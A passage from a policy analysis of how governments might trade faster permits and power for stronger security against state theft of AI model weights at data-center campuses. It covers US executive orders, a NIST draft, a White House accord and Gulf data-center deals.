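The conditions are also hard to enforce. IFP cites the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, which lets the Commerce Department take back money from companies that break their conditions. But a government can't take back the time a developer has saved by building faster. Once a campus is running, its developer already has most of what it wanted, and officials would be reluctant to shut down a site worth tens of billions of dollars. A government could reduce this problem by giving its help in stages, for example by approving each additional gigawatt only after the previous one had passed a red-team test.

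### Does the time gained cover the time security takes?

Governments could remove long delays. Datta gives the example of the Cardinal Hickory transmission line in the American Midwest, whose public review began in 2014. It had its first approvals from local governments and three federal agencies by 2020, but lawsuits then delayed it, and builders finished it in 2024. According to IFP, a new transmission line takes ten years on average. A deal that cut a quarter of that time would save 2.5 years, which is more than the 1.5 to 2 years that Harris and Harris's expert thought SL4 would take.

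But the security program and the wait for power overlap. If power takes T months without the deal, the deal saves g months and security takes S months, the opening comes after

max(T − g, S) months.

A developer that would otherwise have done no security work benefits from the deal whenever S is less than T. The table assumes that the deal cuts the wait for power by a third. That figure and the 60-month wait in the last row are invented. The other two waits are the Carnegie estimates for typical American sites.

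| Site | Opening without the deal | Opening if security takes 18 months | Opening if security takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own power | Month 18 | Month 18, no gain | Month 24, six months later |
| Waiting for the grid | Month 30 | Month 20, ten months sooner | Month 24, six months sooner |
| Very large site that needs a new power line | Month 60 | Month 40, 20 months sooner | Month 40, 20 months sooner |

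The exchange therefore works well for the multi-gigawatt campuses IFP has in mind but badly for a developer that can put its own turbines on site. If factories gave customers in the zones priority for equipment, a developer outside them would wait longer for its turbines. It might then find the offer so hard to refuse that joining would be close to mandatory.

A deal that brings power sooner also leaves less time to finish security work without delaying the site. At a site that waits 30 months for the grid, a 24-month security program delays nothing. If the deal brings power in month 20, the security work finishes last, and the developer has a new reason to ask officials to relax the security standard.

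In the Carnegie model, opening a one-gigawatt campus six months sooner is worth about $3.5 billion to its owner. That is roughly the most a government could ask a company to spend on protection in return, unless the company also valued the protection itself. Faster permits are better suited to compensating developers for walls and vetted equipment than for strict working rules, which hold up every experiment and slow research every year. At a 10% slowdown, a developer would lose six months of progress in five years, while opening one campus six months early would probably add less than six months to its lead.

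### What US orders and standards require

The US government had tried a weaker version of the exchange shortly before IFP published its plan. On January 14, 2025, President Joe Biden signed an order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directing the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. Applicants would propose security measures, including limits on access by people and materials, and officials would consider those proposals when choosing winners.

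The leases were to require technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. The order named AI model weights among the property to protect, whether companies developed, used or only stored them at the site. NIST and its AI Safety Institute would select the standards after consulting the two departments and the Director of National Intelligence.

Biden's order set a target of starting construction by January 1, 2026, and reaching full capacity by the end of 2027. By the expert's longer estimate, those 24 months would have been just enough to reach SL4 if the security work had begun on the first day. But the order called for existing standards and did not name a level such as SL4. IFP judged the order's requirements too weak to prevent theft.

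The order also saved companies rather little time in return. IFP complained that the order made land available without a full plan for faster permits, and that it required new clean power for every campus. Companies would have had to match their electricity use with clean power hour by hour, pay market rent for the land and cover the agencies' costs for environmental reviews.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025. His replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), does much more to speed construction but requires no security standard in exchange. A project can qualify if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand or its sponsor commits at least $500 million. Qualifying projects may get loans, grants, tax incentives, federal land and faster environmental reviews. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, officials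 will normally presume that the aid alone does not trigger a NEPA review.

The new order mentions national security several times, mostly as a reason to help a project or as a general limit on that help. Agencies could still require developers to protect model weights as a condition of a particular lease or loan. But developers can now ask for faster treatment without offering better security, so the government has less to offer in exchange for security improvements.

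The reversal also makes any future offer less credible. Biden's order lasted six months, while a campus takes about two years to build. A developer that redesigned a campus in the spring of 2025 to win a federal lease would have paid for the changes and might have received nothing in return. Companies will want such terms in a signed contract or a law before they spend much to meet them.

Trump's AI Action Plan, released the same day as his order, recommends "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers", as quoted in ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would lead the work with industry. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the plan also calls for military and intelligence data centers that can resist attacks by the most capable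 states. That level of protection resembles SL5, but it would apply to the government's own work, not to the campuses where companies train commercial models.

The plan, reproduced in ETO Agora's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also encourages developers to release open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so guarding them against theft would achieve nothing, and a security standard would have to identify which models and sites need protection.

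NIST published a first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July 2026, a year after the plan. The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It recommends continuous identity checks for every user and device, logs of users' queries to help catch distillation, and hardware that keeps data encrypted while chips process it. It adds that some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves. These measures would all help to protect weights.

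The draft, numbered SP 800-239, covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. Those include the parts of a campus that are hardest to change later, so a developer that breaks ground now will get federal advice on its software before any on its buildings. Guo and Tomlinson also write that AI data centers lack established security standards. The public could comment on the draft until September 25, and private companies will not have to follow the final version.

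| Document | Protection it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, January 2025 | Cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards at leased federal sites | Agencies, and companies once they signed a lease; revoked in July 2025 |
| Trump's order, July 2025 | No security standard as a condition of help | Agencies |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | New standards for high-security data centers | Nobody; it makes recommendations |
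| NIST draft, July 2026 | Measures for the computing environment | Nobody; companies may use it voluntarily |

None of these documents currently obliges a developer to protect a private campus against state theft.

### The White House accord and proposals in Congress

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, two pages of voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls concern what models can do, such as helping with chemical weapons or breaking into computer systems. Mascellino mentions neither the theft of model weights nor campus security.

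Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The same day, Trump also backed building more data centers (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). The government could have asked for better-protected buildings in return.

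The companies could still add some protection themselves. According to Mascellino, they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. Those standards could include limits on who can copy the model weights. An outside auditor could check those limits without any new construction.

Some members of Congress want formal oversight. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would place frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

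Federal oversight focused on model releases would protect campuses only indirectly. A regulator might refuse to approve a model whose developer guards it badly, but the months in which a theft does the most damage would already be over. Inspectors inside a company could check its security sooner, if their instructions covered it.

Some legislators have already drafted language about theft. An amendment dated June 18, 2026, on the House Rules Committee's website (2026), lists possible theft of an AI system by certain foreign states as a danger. It also mentions unauthorized copying of model weights and systematic querying, the method used for distillation. A future law could build on this wording, although defining the threat is much easier than writing a security standard for a building.

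People also disagree about who should do the checking. Nolan quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, who argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency that outsiders can question, but IFP's plan relies heavily on intelligence and defense agencies. Critics quoted by Nolan worry that secret government rules for AI could give some companies a head start. A secret building standard would have the same effect, since small developers couldn't plan for it. However, a published list of a campus's defenses would help attackers. A government could publish the construction requirements and keep the red team's methods and results secret.

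### Building faster in the Gulf

Foreign governments can also offer developers faster construction. In May 2025, Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centers there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from a project that Google.org helps fund, reports that such countries offer plentiful energy, quick permits, subsidies and state investment funds. In the United States, some counties have stopped approving new data centers, and several states are considering doing the same.

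Supporters also argue that Gulf states may turn to China if they can't get American AI, whereas a country that runs its data centers on American chips has a reason to stay aligned with the United States. This argument has some force because owners replace AI chips every few years and would need American approval each time. But the United States would also depend on the host country. Brookings warns that a host could use its campuses as leverage in a dispute, and moving them elsewhere would be slow and expensive.

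The Gulf's advantage in construction time is small. By the Carnegie estimates, a typical large project takes only two months less in the UAE than in the United States, and an American site with its own power is faster still. If building abroad raises the probability of theft in the break-even rule's starting example from 0.2 to 0.3, the campus would have to add more than 0.8 months to the leader's eight-month lead to be worthwhile. Opening one campus two months sooner might add between 0.3 and 2 months to the lead, so the gain might not cover the extra risk. The case for building in the Gulf is stronger when a developer can't find the power in the United States at all, because the alternative is then less computing capacity rather than a two-month wait.

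The risk of theft is probably higher abroad. IFP argues that spies are less likely to attempt a theft in the United States and less likely to succeed, partly because American intelligence services can respond more freely there. Brookings adds that foreign governments may have legal powers to make companies hand over data or change how they operate. Physical barriers don't help if local authorities can order staff to let them in. Encrypting the model weights would help if the company kept the keys in the United States, but the chips abroad still have to use the weights, and commercial chips don't yet reliably protect the weights from someone with physical access.

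Much therefore depends on the security terms of the agreements, and little about those terms is public. Brookings discusses the agreements but gives none. The United States could impose such terms because it controls exports of the chips. An export license could require the same protection for model weights that Biden's order would have required in a lease on federal land.

Data centers also face the risk of military attack. On March 1, 2026, after the US military began Operation Epic Fury, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the data center in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work.

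Losing a campus to strikes like these can shrink a developer's lead as much as a theft can. A fast-growing developer that lost a fifth of its computing power this way would fall more than two months behind its plan and stay behind until it replaced the lost capacity. Shielding against stray radio signals does not protect against drones. Brookings mentions reinforced or underground buildings and air defenses, but doubts that they would reliably stop a long campaign by cheap drones or protect the power supply.

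Brookings wants governments to decide which work can go to which country, instead of accepting or rejecting foreign campuses in general. Customers get faster answers from a nearby data center, while training can happen almost anywhere. A thief also gains much less from a model that has been on sale for several months than from a new one. A government could reasonably let companies run older models in the Gulf and require them to keep unreleased models at protected sites at home. If American electricity is short, that rule would still slow the training of new models, but serving customers from abroad would free some domestic capacity.

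### Should governments require security before the standard is ready?

A mandate written today could easily require the wrong things, because the SL5 draft is unfinished and NIST's draft leaves out buildings. An agency might force every developer to put up a separate building when shielding a few rows of racks would have been enough. Developers might then spend their security budgets on passing inspections and neglect threats that the rule's writers had missed.

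A security rule that delayed every American campus would help foreign rivals, because it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Little is publicly known about China's rules for protecting its models. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so they have less reason to guard them, and security work may delay them less. They still have unreleased models and secret methods to protect.

These arguments are strong against a detailed rule for every campus, but weaker against requirements that stay useful when the details change, such as leaving enough space and structural strength to add shielding, or routing the cables for a protected hall separately. Guo and Tomlinson recommend designing security in from the start because it lowers the cost of fixing problems later. Suppose such preparations cost $500 million at a one-gigawatt campus and would prevent a three-month retrofit delay that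 would cost $1.8 billion. They are worth paying for if the developer has at least a 28% chance of needing them. The price and the delay are invented, but the example shows that builders don't have to be sure of the final standard before they prepare for it.

Governments can also specify a result and let developers choose how to achieve it. A red team can then test whether it can steal the weights, regardless of how the campus is built. The test has to be demanding, because a two-week exercise by a small team would provide little evidence that a campus meets SL4, which is meant to stop year-long state operations.

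While standards for protecting buildings are still improving, governments can offer developers faster power in return for meeting them. Mistakes in buildings last for decades, and a voluntary offer does less damage than a mandate if the standard turns out to be wrong, because a developer can decline and wait for power like everyone else. But the developers in the greatest hurry are the most likely to decline, and a foreign intelligence service can then steal from them. Measures that need no construction, such as limits on outgoing data and on the number of people with access, are better suited to a rule for all frontier developers, because agencies can correct a bad rule about data transfers within weeks.
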